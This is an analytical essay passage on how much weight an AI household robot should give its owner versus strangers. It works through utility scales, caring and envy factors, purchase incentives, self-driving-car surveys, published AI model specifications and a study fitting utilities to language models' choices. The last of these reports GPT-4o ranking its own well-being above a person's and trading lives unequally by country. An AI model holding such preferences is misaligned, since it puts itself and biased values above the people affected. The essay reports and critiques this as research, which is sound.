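The British economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1871 that nobody could ever find that rate, because if one mind were a thousand times as susceptible to everything as another, nobody could detect the difference. In Russell's example, Alice may value a pinprick at −1 and a lollipop at +1, or value them at −1,000 and +1,000. Either way, she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, went further and said that comparing different people's utilities is meaningless.

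Russell is much less pessimistic. He suspects that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors. A machine could start with broad assumptions about human scales and learn about individuals by watching them, perhaps with help from neuroscience. He finds it odd to insist that Alice enjoys a lollipop a thousand times more than Bob if their smiles, lip-smacking and brain responses are the same.

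This is a good answer to Jevons's factor of a thousand, though it assumes that people who react similarly have similar feelings, which observing their choices could never confirm. It helps less with a factor of two or three, which matters just as much when the owner weight is itself 2 or 3. A household robot would also learn far more about Harriet's scale than about a stranger's in Somalia.

If everyone's preferences could be measured on one scale, one person's might outweigh everyone else's. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a person whose pleasures and pains are so much more intense than anyone else's that maximising the sum means giving him everything. Russell doesn't think we can dismiss the monster as a fantasy, because humans are utility monsters compared with rats, and public policy treats us that way. Giving an owner extra weight deliberately creates a mild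 utility monster. With *w* at 5, Robbie acts as if everything that happened to Harriet mattered to her five times as much as it does.

### Equal ranges, equal variance and minutes

A designer who can't measure the rate of exchange can stipulate one. *Relative utilitarianism* puts everyone on the 0-to-1 scale from the two-person proof and treats their ranges as equal. The strength of a preference is then measured as a difference in probability. If a cooked dinner is 0.3 above a ready meal on Harriet's scale, the improvement is worth as much to her as a 30-percentage-point increase in her chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst.

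Karni and Weymark derive this rule by adding an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's premises. If two people have opposite preferences between two options, equally strong on this measure, and everyone else is indifferent, the axiom requires the AI to be indifferent too. For example, if both preferences have a strength of 0.3 and the weights are *a* and *b*, then 0.3*a* − 0.3*b* = 0, so *a* = *b*. They prove that every pair of people has such a conflict, provided each person cares about some choice that leaves everyone else indifferent. All the weights are therefore equal.

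They treat people as if everyone had the same capacity for well-being, but do not claim that this is true. Following the economist Lionel Robbins, they regard treating people this way as an ethical choice. A designer who wants to favour the owner can openly make a different choice, and have the AI be indifferent between satisfying the owner's preference and satisfying a stranger's that is *w* times as strong. At a weight of 5, a preference of Harriet's with strength 0.1 balances one of Omar's with strength 0.5. No preference can be stronger than 1, so any preference of Harriet's stronger than 0.2 outweighs any single stranger's, however much the stranger stands to lose.

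The result therefore depends heavily on which outcomes the designer includes when measuring the range. Suppose the list has three: Robbie cooks for Harriet, which is worth 3 to her and 0 to Omar; it mends Omar's bicycle, which is worth 0 to her and 4 to him in his own units; or it does neither. Once the ranges are made equal, the dinner and the bicycle each count for 1, so Robbie cooks if *w* is 2.

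Now the designer adds a cruise to the list, which Harriet values at 30 and Omar at 0. Robbie can't arrange a cruise tonight, and nobody has changed their mind about dinner or bicycles. But Harriet's range has grown from 3 to 30, so her dinner counts for only 0.1. With her weight of 2, it scores 0.2 against 1 for the bicycle, so Robbie mends the bicycle. Her effective weight has fallen from 2 to 0.2, and the designer would have to raise *w* above 10 for Robbie to cook her dinner. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that such reversals are arguably an unsatisfactory feature of the rule.

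The list can also be too short. If the worst outcome listed for Harriet is missing dinner and the worst for a stranger is starving to death, giving them equal ranges makes her dinner count as much as his life. One remedy is to measure everybody from the same two points. Russell mentions fixing immediate death at 0 and a maximally happy life at 1, so the cruise no longer changes anything. But on that scale, the strength of a preference depends on how much risk of death a person would accept to satisfy it. If one person would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for a cooked dinner and an otherwise similar person would accept only 1 in 100,000, the first person's preference for the dinner would count about ten times as much.

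The designer can instead equalise the variance by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from that person's average across the list. This gives one extreme outcome less influence on a long list. The table shows how much Harriet's dinner counts when Omar's bicycle counts for 1, before any owner weight. The long list has 33 outcomes like each of the original three.

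| How the designer sets the unit | Before adding the cruise | After adding the cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges, either list | 1 | 0.10 |
| Equal variance, 3 outcomes | 1 | 0.10 |
| Equal variance, 99 outcomes | 1 | 0.44 |

The drawback is that the variance depends on how finely the designer divides up the outcomes. Suppose the designer replaces the one cooked dinner on the original list with eight different ones, all equally good for Harriet and all worth nothing to Omar. Omar's bicycle now counts for a third more than any of her dinners, only because the designer described food in more detail. Giving everyone's preferences the same range avoids this, because extra copies of an outcome don't change anyone's best or worst outcome.

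A common currency doesn't depend on a list. Russell suggests time, since everyone has very roughly the same amount of it, and one could compare both lollipops and pinpricks with five more minutes in an airport departure lounge. If Harriet would wait at most 30 minutes for a cooked dinner and Omar would wait two hours to have his bicycle mended, the bicycle counts for four times as much as the dinner. At an owner weight of 2, Robbie mends the bicycle, whereas it cooked when both people's preferences were given equal ranges on the original list. But this assumes that giving up a minute is equally bad for everyone. On a day when Harriet has to meet the secretary-general, she will wait less time for dinner than somebody with a free evening, even if she is just as hungry.

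Each method requires a judgment about what to treat as equal between people: the distance from worst to best, the typical variation, or the value of a minute. An owner weight of 2 means something different under each method, so a designer who states the weight also has to state the scale.

### When the owner cares about the stranger

Suppose the designer has settled on a scale. Harriet's utility may still include Omar's welfare, because she may care what happens to him. Russell separates a person's own well-being, such as their warmth, food and safety, from their concern for the well-being of others, while noting that some people dispute whether the two come apart neatly. A *caring factor* is the amount by which one person's utility rises for each unit of another person's own well-being. If *x* is Harriet's own well-being and *y* is Omar's, then

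$$U_{\text{Harriet}} = x + c\,y, \qquad U_{\text{Omar}} = y + d\,x,$$

where *c* is how much she cares about him and *d* is how much he cares about her. The AI's weighted sum is

$$w(x + c\,y) + (y + d\,x) = (w + d)\,x + (1 + wc)\,y.$$

Harriet's own well-being therefore counts (*w* + *d*)/(1 + *wc*) times as much as Omar's. The formula is the same if each cares about the other's whole utility instead, as long as *cd* is less than 1. The table gives this effective ratio when Omar doesn't care about Harriet (*d* = 0).

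| Owner weight *w* | She cares a little (*c* = 0.1) | She is indifferent (*c* = 0) | She is slightly hostile (*c* = −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 20 | Omar's well-being counts for nothing |
| 40 | 8 | 40 | Robbie gains by harming Omar |

If Harriet cares even a little about Omar's well-being, there is a limit to how much more the robot can weigh her well-being than his. With *c* at 0.1, the ratio never reaches 10, however large *w* is, because even a completely loyal robot weighs Omar's well-being as Harriet would. A designer who wants Harriet's well-being to count five times as much as Omar's has to set *w* at 10. If two people each care about the other as much as about themselves, the ratio is 1 at any weight, so it makes no difference which of them owns the robot.

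This changes the result in the Somalia example, where Robbie stayed to cook at an owner weight of 20. Suppose the earlier figures measure only each person's own well-being, and Harriet also cares about each stranger's well-being with a factor of 0.1. Her utility is then 2 + 1.7 = 3.7 if Robbie heats a meal and leaves now, compared with 3 if it cooks dinner. Robbie would stay only if Harriet's well-being counted more than 17 times as much as each stranger's. Because her concern for the strangers keeps that ratio below 10, Robbie heats the meal and leaves even at an owner weight of a million.

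Kindness from the person who doesn't own the robot has the opposite effect. If Omar cares about Harriet with a factor of 0.5 and she is indifferent to him, an impartial robot already counts her well-being 1.5 times as much as his, and an owner weight of 5 raises that to 5.5. To the complaint that this punishes people for being nice, Russell replies that in this model the nicer person doesn't resent the result and would resist any attempt to reverse it. He asks readers who find this unrealistic to imagine that the selfish person is the nicer one's newborn daughter. His reply is harder to accept when the selfish person is a neighbour who owns the robot.

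### Malice and envy

In the last column of the table, *c* is −0.05, which means Harriet dislikes Omar mildly. She would give up one unit of her own well-being only if Omar lost more than 20 as a result. But once *w* passes 20, Omar's well-being enters the sum with a minus sign, and Robbie will trample his flower bed even when the pavement is just as quick. A positive weight on Omar's utility no longer protects him, because the damage now raises Harriet's utility. For any negative *c*, the danger begins when *w* exceeds 1/|*c*|.

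Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes money-burning and vendetta games in which people are willing to make others worse off, even at a loss to themselves. Harsanyi left preferences based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" out of the sum, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Russell agrees that designers could reasonably bias the sum cautiously against such preferences. In the formula, this means replacing a negative *c* with zero.

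In a reply to Harsanyi, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues for ignoring concern for other people's welfare, whether kind or malicious, where it makes someone's preferences depart from their own welfare. With both caring factors at zero, the ratio is *w*, as the designer would expect from the weight. But leaving out kindness can make Robbie act against everyone's wishes. At an owner weight of 20, it would again stay and cook, although both Harriet and the people in Somalia would rather it heated a meal and left. Leaving out Harriet's malice doesn't have this effect when Omar cares only about himself. If she prefers a plan that also benefits him, the gain to her own well-being must outweigh her annoyance, so the plan still raises the sum when her malice is left out.

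Some hostility may come from false beliefs. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi distinguishes people's actual preferences from their informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts. If Harriet dislikes Omar only because she wrongly believes that he steals her post, her informed preferences contain no malice towards him, so the designer doesn't need to remove any.

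Envy is harder to deal with, and Russell thinks it a more common source of negative caring than sadism. An envious person loses utility when somebody else is better off than they are, and a proud person gains utility from being ahead. Suppose Harriet cares about Omar with a factor of 0.14 but also envies him, losing 0.2 for every unit by which his well-being exceeds hers. In Russell's simplified model, which also lets her gain at the same rate when she is ahead, her utility is

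$$x + 0.14\,y - 0.2\,(y - x) = 1.2\,x - 0.06\,y.$$

Dividing by 1.2 changes only the unit and gives *x* − 0.05*y*. She therefore makes the same choices as someone with no envy or kindness and a caring factor of −0.05. Russell makes the same point about kinder people, noting that someone who cares a lot but is envious is hard to tell from someone who cares a little and isn't envious. He also warns against discarding pride and envy too quickly, because they may be essential to self-esteem.

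The designer can't tell these cases apart but still has to decide what to remove. At an owner weight of 40, removing only the envy leaves Harriet with a caring factor of 0.14, so her own well-being counts about 6 times as much as Omar's. If the designer instead treats the same choices as plain malice and sets the factor to zero, her well-being counts 40 times as much as Omar's.

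## Choosing the owner's weight

A designer who has put everyone's preferences on one scale and dealt with malice must still choose the owner's weight, and Harsanyi's theorem permits any positive value. Russell makes two suggestions, both about money. Robbie's loyalty might depend on what Harriet paid, and a society that wants Robbie to help other people may have to compensate her.

### The lowest weight that sells

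If nobody will buy a robot that leaves for Somalia on its first evening, there must be a minimum weight on the owner's preferences at which people will buy one. To work out that weight with invented figures, suppose a day of Robbie's service is worth $20 to Harriet, and the robot costs her $12 a day over its lifetime. Each morning Robbie compares the good it could do at home with the good it could do elsewhere. The good elsewhere is always at least 10 times as large, and the chance that it is more than *r* times as large is 10/*r*. It is therefore more than 20 times as large on half of all days, and more than 1,000 times as large on one day in a hundred.

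Robbie leaves whenever this ratio exceeds the owner weight. If *w* is at least 10, Robbie is away on a fraction 10/*w* of days, and Harriet will buy it only if

$$20\left(1 - \frac{10}{w}\right) \geq 12.$$

Robbie must be at home on at least 60% of days, so 10/*w* can be at most 0.4 and *w* must be at least 25. At a weight of 5, Robbie would be away every day.

If the robot cost $18 a day, it would have to stay at home on 90% of days, which requires a weight of 100. This fits Russell's suggestion that loyalty should rise with the price. But the required weight also falls as the buyer values the service more. At $12 a day, a neighbour who values it at $60 would buy a robot with a weight of 12.5, while one who values it at $13 would insist on 130.

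A weight of 25 is the lowest at which Harriet would buy the AI. She would also buy it at a weight of a million, and would prefer that weight if she were indifferent to other people, so the purchase condition does not prevent servility. The minimum weight also depends on things unrelated to what strangers are owed. If the manufacturer raises its price from $12 to $18 to make more profit, the minimum rises from 25 to 100. Strangers may then lose four times as much for each unit Harriet gains, although they had no part in the sale and receive none of the money.

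The condition is more useful to a designer who thinks everyone matters equally and wants to sell robots only because they will help strangers. Suppose a robot costs $12 a day, the values households place on a day's service are spread evenly from $0 to $40, and each robot finds its own people to help. The table shows what 100 households would do over 100 days. A day counts as an emergency if the good a robot could do outside the household is more than 1,000 times the owner's benefit.

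| Owner weight | Days each robot is at home | Households that buy | Days of outside help | Emergencies answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | 55% | 45 | 2,045 | 45 |
| 25 | 60% | 50 | 2,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 90% | 67 | 667 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If every day of help counts the same, the best weight is about 22. If nearly all the good comes from helping in the emergencies, the designer should choose a much higher weight, because a robot that gives its owner a weight of 1,000 still leaves to help in them, and more households own one. So even a completely impartial designer might give the owner a large weight, but couldn't choose a number without knowing how the good is spread across days.

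### Paying the owner instead

Compensation could remove the need for extra weight. If society pays Harriet $20 for every day that Robbie is away, she loses nothing when it leaves and will buy it even at a weight of 1. Taxpayers then pay to keep her as a customer, whereas a higher weight would have Robbie leave some people without help. The payments are worthwhile in this example because each day away does at least ten times as much good as a day at home.

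However, only Harriet knows what a day of service is worth to her, and she has a reason to exaggerate. Society could pay everyone a flat rate, such as the cost of hiring a cook, but this would underpay the owners who depend on their robots most. Money also can't make up for every absence. If Harriet needs Robbie to help her out of bed, a payment that evening doesn't change the fact that she spent the day there without help.

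### What people say about self-driving cars

The purchase condition assumes that buyers calculate what they would lose on average. There are no sales figures for altruistic household robots, but psychologists have asked people about self-driving cars, which raise the same problem because they may have to choose between killing their passenger and killing several pedestrians. If all lives count equally on the common scale, a car with an owner weight of *w* sacrifices its owner only to save more than *w* other people.

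In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, with 451 participants, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved. When judging what is moral, most people therefore seem to accept a weight somewhere below 10 for the passenger.

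People were less willing to buy a car that minimised casualties than one that protected its passengers. In a survey of 259 people, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 19 for the car that minimised casualties and 50 for the one that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. Another 267 people divided 100 points between several algorithms. The median share for the one that would kill its own passenger to save ten people was 50 both when they judged its morality and when they considered other people's cars, but 33 when they considered buying one.

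Governments could require all cars to minimise casualties, but in the last survey, of 393 people, such a rule lowered the median likelihood of buying one from 59 to 21. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the rule could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying a safer technology. This is the same as the Somalia problem, but here the survey provides some evidence for it.

A crash that forces the choice is extremely rare, so a passenger gives up almost nothing on average by riding in an impartial car. Under the purchase condition, the participants should therefore have been willing to buy one at a weight of 1. They instead judged the car by the one terrible case they were shown. If real buyers do the same, the lowest weight at which they will buy a car may be much higher than a calculation of average benefits suggests.

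We can't infer that weight from the surveys, because the purchase questions contrasted minimising casualties with protecting passengers almost regardless of the harm to others. A car with a weight of 5 might have sold well. A commentary, also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that the questions do not fully capture people's willingness to buy. One asked for "relative willingness" to have a car with each algorithm, and somebody can prefer one car to another without intending to buy either.

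Later results are mixed. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. Most people's choice of car roughly followed their moral views. In the UK, 46% would buy a car that saved the most lives and 23% one that saved its occupants. In Japan, 57% would buy a car that saved pedestrians and 16% one that saved its occupants. But when participants imagined a young relative who would often be a passenger, the share choosing to save the occupants rose to 57% in the UK and 40% in Japan.

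Takaguchi and colleagues also had participants choose between cars at different prices, which is closer to a test of price-based loyalty. On average, British participants would have needed a discount of about £3,170 to accept a car that saved its occupants instead of the most people, and Japanese participants about £6,470, so both groups would on average pay extra for less loyalty. However, a large minority of the British participants, 65 people, preferred the car that saved its occupants. The same article reviews an earlier survey of 580 people in China, which found that people would pay more for a car that protected its occupants.

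Other experiments also found less selfishness than one might expect. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that most participants who took the passenger's point of view favoured sacrificing the passenger, though they were more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian than participants who took the pedestrian's point of view. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) report a surprisingly high willingness to sacrifice oneself in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*. The crashes in all these experiments were imagined, so participants risked nothing by choosing to sacrifice themselves.

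Takaguchi and colleagues suggest letting each buyer choose the car's ethical setting, which for a robot would mean letting Harriet set *w*. In the UK, 74% of participants initially said they were likely to buy a driverless car, but only 47% said so if every car had to save its occupants in a collision. Willingness also fell if every car had to save pedestrians or save the most lives. These results give only limited support for letting buyers choose, because the researchers asked the first question before describing the rules a car might follow, and they never asked how likely people were to buy a car if they could choose its setting. Letting Harriet set *w* also means that the setting protects strangers only if she wants it to.

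### How partial people already are

Instead of asking what sells, a designer could copy the partiality that people show in ordinary life. Psychologists call the decline in generosity towards more distant people *social discounting*. Howard Rachlin and Bryan Jones measured it by asking people to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, and then to choose between money for themselves and a fixed sum, usually $75, for the person at a given place on the list. In *Social discounting and delay discounting* (2008), they report that the amount people would give up fits the formula

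$$v = \frac{V}{1 + kN},$$

where *V* is what the other person would receive, *N* is that person's place on the list, and *k* measures how quickly generosity falls. A person's own dollar therefore counts 1 + *kN* times as much as a dollar for person *N*. If *k* is 0.05, for example, it counts 1.5 times as much as a dollar for the tenth person and 6 times as much as one for the hundredth. This is a different weight for each relationship, whereas the owner weight treats Harriet's sister and a stranger in Somalia alike.

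Evolutionary psychologists use a similar measure, the *welfare trade-off ratio*. Someone with a ratio of 0.5 towards a friend counts their own money twice as much as the friend's, so they will give up at most $50 for the friend to get $100.

Rachlin and Jones found that these ratios fall as the stakes rise, because people discount larger sums more steeply. This doesn't prove that the weight on *utility* changes, so a fixed *w* could still describe human partiality. Suppose Harriet and a friend each have $1,000, each person's utility is the logarithm of their money, and Harriet counts her own utility double. She will forgo a gain of up to about $37 so that her friend can gain $75, and $37 is 49% of the friend's gain. If the friend would gain $75,000, she will forgo up to about $7,700, or only 10%. Her weight is 2 in both cases, but the ratio in dollars falls because each extra dollar adds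 less utility as a person's gain grows.

Another problem with copying these ratios into *w* is that Harriet's utility function already includes her concern for other people. Suppose her own well-being matters to her six times as much as Omar's, so her caring factor is 1/6, and Omar doesn't care about her. If the designer sets *w* to 6, Robbie weights her well-being 6/(1 + 6 × 1/6) = 3 times as much as Omar's. To reproduce her ratio of 6, Robbie would have to consider only her preferences, like the loyal robot that delayed the plane.

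### Rules without a number

The companies behind today's AI assistants favour their customers without stating a weight. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 uses "principals" roughly as lawyers do, to mean those Claude acts for. They are Anthropic itself, the businesses that deploy Claude, and its users. Claude should still consider everyone else's interests. When it negotiates for a user, for instance, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. When a request could hurt someone, Claude is supposed to weigh factors such as the likelihood and severity of the harm, and Anthropic leaves the balance to Claude's judgment.

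OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then the user's. Text from third parties, such as a web page the model reads, has no authority by default. This ranking determines whose instructions the model follows, not how much anyone's welfare matters. Separate limits on harmful behaviour protect third parties. In 2025, OpenAI added an instruction that models should not act directly to benefit humanity unless somebody tells them to.

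No single owner weight matches these rules. A Robbie that followed OpenAI's rules would never leave for Somalia on its own initiative, however many people there needed help, which would require an unlimited *w*. It would also refuse to tamper with the secretary-general's plane, even for a large benefit to Harriet, which would require a small *w*. How much it favors Harriet depends on whether it would be harming strangers or only failing to help them.

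Who makes these decisions also matters. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that whose interests count is a governance question that engineering alone can't answer, and that the people an AI system affects need ways to contest the decision. Publishing the owner's weight would at least give them a number to dispute, but only if the AI acted on it.

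### The exchange rates in language models' answers

A model might have weights that nobody chose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure them by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and then found the utilities that best fitted the answers. To compare people from different countries, they varied the number of lives, *N*, and fitted a curve for each country *X*:

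$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X.$$

The exchange rate between two countries comes from the numbers of lives at which their curves have the same height. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, about 10 American lives were worth one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

In a later version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted 92% of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for a program that answered at random. Although its answers were consistent, an exchange rate of 10 is not the same as a weight of 10. In a weighted sum, saving 100 people instead of 10 adds ten times as much as saving 10 instead of one. On a logarithmic curve, the two improvements are equal, so a model with these utilities is not adding up people's welfare with fixed weights.

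The logarithm can also turn a mild preference into a very large exchange rate. Suppose two countries' curves have the same slope *a*, and one is 1.15 units higher than the other. If *a* is 0.5, the exchange rate is about 10 to 1. If *a* is 0.25, because the model's preferences depend less on the number of lives, the rate is about 100 to 1, even though its preference between the countries is no stronger.

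Critics have focused on the forced choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o was asked whether it would rather save a person from one of the same 11 countries or a person from another. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 24 models. When the models could answer that they had no preference or that it depended, they did so on 48% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences.

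This makes it hard to believe that GPT-4o would trade ten Americans for one Japanese person whenever it had the chance, but it doesn't show that the model is impartial. A model may have learned that "No preference" is the respectable answer, and some decisions have no neutral option, such as when a robot can reach only one of two drowning people. The relevant test is how a model acts when it has a real task to do, and there is less evidence about that. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the held-out answers on average, but the paper reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

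A designer who had chosen an owner weight and wanted to train it into a language model would face the same gap. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly whose members were played by a language model. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91%. But when they asked it open-ended questions, it picked the option with its highest utility only 30% of the time, down from 37% before the training. A designer could probably train such a model to answer as if its owner counted five times as much as a stranger, and still not know how it would act when the owner wanted something.

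## Testing a fixed weight for servility and abandonment

If a designer closed that gap, Robbie would act exactly on its owner weight, and the designer could test a weight by working out what Robbie would do with it. Two situations show the difficulty, one where too high a weight makes Robbie servile and one where too low a weight makes it abandon Harriet.

The two situations come from Russell's stories, but the figures are invented. Robbie can save Harriet's meeting by delaying the secretary-general's plane. The meeting is worth 1 unit to her, and the delay takes 2 units from each of the plane's 300 passengers, 600 in total. That evening, Robbie can cook Harriet's dinner, also worth 1 unit, or leave home and give 500 strangers 3 units each, 1,500 in total. If Robbie leaves tonight, it will also leave every night after that, because other strangers will need the same help.

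Robbie delays the plane if *w* is above 600, and it stays to cook only if *w* is above 1,500.

| Owner weight | The plane | The dinner |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Leaves it alone | Leaves Harriet without dinner |
| 1,000 | Delays it | Leaves Harriet without dinner |
| 2,000 | Delays it | Cooks |

At a weight of 1,000, Robbie commits both servility and abandonment on the same day. It keeps 300 passengers waiting for Harriet's sake, then goes out and leaves her hungry. If the weight is raised to 2,000, Robbie cooks her dinner but still keeps the passengers waiting. If it is lowered to 300, Robbie no longer keeps them waiting but still leaves Harriet hungry.

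With different figures, a fixed weight could have passed. If Robbie could help only 100 strangers, leaving home would do 300 units of good, and any weight between 300 and 600 would pass. A designer who tests a robot on a few mild cases may well find a weight that works for all of them.

### The condition that a fixed weight must meet

The test uses two ratios. Let *R* be the largest ratio of the good outsiders miss out on to the owner's benefit at which the AI should still serve her. Let *H* be the smallest ratio of harm to the owner's benefit at which the AI should refuse. In the example, *R* is 1,500 and *H* is 600.

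An AI with a fixed weight serves its owner whenever the ratio is below *w* and stops when the ratio is above it. To avoid abandonment, *w* must be at least *R*. To avoid servility, it must be at most *H*. A fixed weight can therefore pass only if

$$R \leq H.$$

Nobody can measure *R* and *H*, because they depend on moral judgments about particular cases. They also cover every situation the AI might face, so considering one more situation can raise *R* or lower *H*, but it can never lower *R* or raise *H*. A weight that passes in ten situations may therefore fail in an eleventh, but if two situations together rule out every weight, adding more situations won't make any weight acceptable.

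*H* may be very low, as Hanson's complaint about theft suggests. If Robbie should not steal $100 for Harriet from somebody who values the money as much as she does, *H* is at most 1, and any favouritism fails the test. Many would condemn the theft even if Harriet valued the money somewhat more than its owner did. That puts *H* below 1, so the impartial robot fails too. Counting the wider effects of theft, such as fear and the cost of locks, as part of the harm softens this result. If these effects triple the harm, the ratio rises to 3 and this case no longer rules out a weight of 2.

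In practice, Robbie will often have a harmless way to get Harriet most of what she wants, which makes the test easier to pass. Suppose it could telephone the secretary-general's office and move the meeting, which would be worth 0.9 to Harriet. Delaying the plane would then gain her only another 0.1, while the passengers would lose 600, so the ratio of their loss to her gain is 6,000. With a weight of 2,000, Robbie makes the call, leaves the plane alone and stays home to cook. The weight fails only when Robbie has no such alternative, which will sometimes happen to a robot that serves a household for years.

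### Who can accept a single weight

The arithmetic does not require *R* to be higher than *H*. Someone who sees no moral difference between harming people and not helping them will find the two verdicts in the example inconsistent. On this view, if Robbie must not make strangers 600 units worse off to give Harriet 1 unit, it also must not leave them 1,500 units worse off than they could have been for the same gain. Someone with this view can choose a single threshold, say 10, and set *w* to 10. Robbie will then leave the plane alone and go to the strangers every evening, and they will not consider its absence from Harriet a fault.

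The philosopher David Sobel argues that people who find impartial morality too demanding already rely on a distinction between harming and not helping. They count what a person loses by helping against the duty to help, but they don't count what strangers lose when she stays at home against letting her stay. If they counted both equally, the strangers' larger loss would settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* disputes this, arguing that the complaint concerns only how much a person loses by doing her duty. Its evidence includes W. D. Ross's moral theory, which forbids killing, lying and breaking promises but otherwise requires everyone to do as much good as possible. A robot built on Ross's theory would never tamper with the plane but would still leave Harriet without dinner every night, so protecting strangers from harm does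 not by itself protect her from abandonment.

Treating harm and failure to help alike may not be enough to make one weight acceptable. Suppose Robbie can save the man having a heart attack, but Harriet's ice cream will melt if it does. Being saved is worth 100 to him, and the melted ice cream is a loss of 0.1 to her. His stake is 1,000 times hers, so Robbie stops to help only if *w* is below 1,000. But it cooks Harriet's dinner only if *w* is above 1,500. Robbie harms nobody in either case, but once again no weight will satisfy someone who wants it to do both.

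Many people would judge these cases differently because the man is in front of Robbie and the strangers are far away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who sees a drowning child while on the way to make an urgent donation that would save two lives. Many think she should stop for the child, which suggests that the duty to rescue is separate from a general duty to do good and stronger than it. Peter Singer and others deny that distance makes a moral difference. A designer who agrees, and who also sees no moral difference between harming and not helping, can judge every case by the size of the gains and losses alone and use a single weight.

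### Robots that can reach more people

The number of strangers in the example depends on Robbie's abilities as much as on their needs. If Harriet is entitled to her dinner however many people need Robbie elsewhere, *R* is three times the number of strangers Robbie can reach. It is 1,500 for 500 strangers and 150,000 for 50,000. In both cases, the plane still carries 300 passengers and *H* is still 600.

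A weight of 400 passes both tests for a robot that can reach at most 100 strangers in an evening. If a later model can reach 500, the designer has to raise the weight above 1,500 to keep it at home. The higher weight also applies in the plane case, so a robot that is better at helping people does more harm to them there for each unit that Harriet gains.

Perhaps Harriet's entitlement has a limit. Few people would want Robbie to stay and cook if it could save a million lives that night, so *R* presumably stops rising somewhere. But a fixed weight passes only if *R* stops at or below *H*. With these figures, that means Harriet loses her dinner as soon as Robbie can reach more than 200 strangers. A fixed weight is therefore acceptable to somebody who agrees with that limit, but not to somebody who would let her keep her dinner until the number reached 10,000.

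### All of the robot's time or none of it

Even if Robbie can divide its time instead of having to choose between staying and going, a moderate weight may not produce a moderate division. Suppose it has 100 hours to allocate, and each hour is worth 1 to Harriet if Robbie spends it at home and 50 to other people if Robbie spends it elsewhere. At a weight of 49, an hour at home adds 49 to the sum and an hour elsewhere adds 50, so Robbie spends no time at home. At a weight of 51, it spends all 100 hours at home. At exactly 50, it is indifferent between all divisions, so no weight makes it prefer to give Harriet 20 hours and everyone else 80.

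This happens because every hour is worth the same, so any weight that justifies giving Harriet the first hour also justifies giving her the hundredth. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, proves the same thing about a donor who may count her own interests more than other people's by a fixed factor. If every dollar is worth the same to her and does the same amount of good when she gives it, she either may keep all her money or must give it all away.

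Real needs are rarely like this. Harriet's first hour of help may get her washed and fed, while the fiftieth gets the skirting boards dusted. Suppose that *x* hours at home are worth 4 ln(1 + *x*) to her, where ln is the natural logarithm. Another hour is then worth 4/(1 + *x*), which starts at 4 and has fallen to 1 by the end of the third hour. If *w* is 5 and an hour elsewhere is worth *v* to other people, Robbie stays at home until

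$$\frac{5 \times 4}{1 + x} = v, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{20}{v} - 1.$$

| Value of an hour to other people (*v*) | Hours at home, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 |

Robbie now divides its time, but the formula does not guarantee Harriet any of it. She gets four hours when an hour elsewhere is worth 4, but none when it is worth 20 or more, even though her own needs are the same. However large the weight *w* is, she gets no time if an hour elsewhere is worth at least 4*w*.

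We could give Harriet a utility function such as 4 ln *x*, which falls without limit as *x* approaches zero. Robbie would then always give her some help. But at a weight of 5 it would stay for only 20/*v* hours, which is one hour when *v* is 20 and six minutes when *v* is 200. A few minutes may be no better than none for somebody who needs help getting out of bed.

The designer has to set *w* to at least 1.25 times *v* to give Harriet at least four hours under the original function. The weight must be at least 5 when an hour elsewhere is worth 4, 25 when it is worth 20, and 250 when it is worth 200. Guaranteeing her a fixed amount of help therefore means raising the weight in proportion to other people's needs. If the same weight also governs what Robbie may do to others, they lose protection as their needs grow.

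### Scheffler's multiplier for a person's own interests

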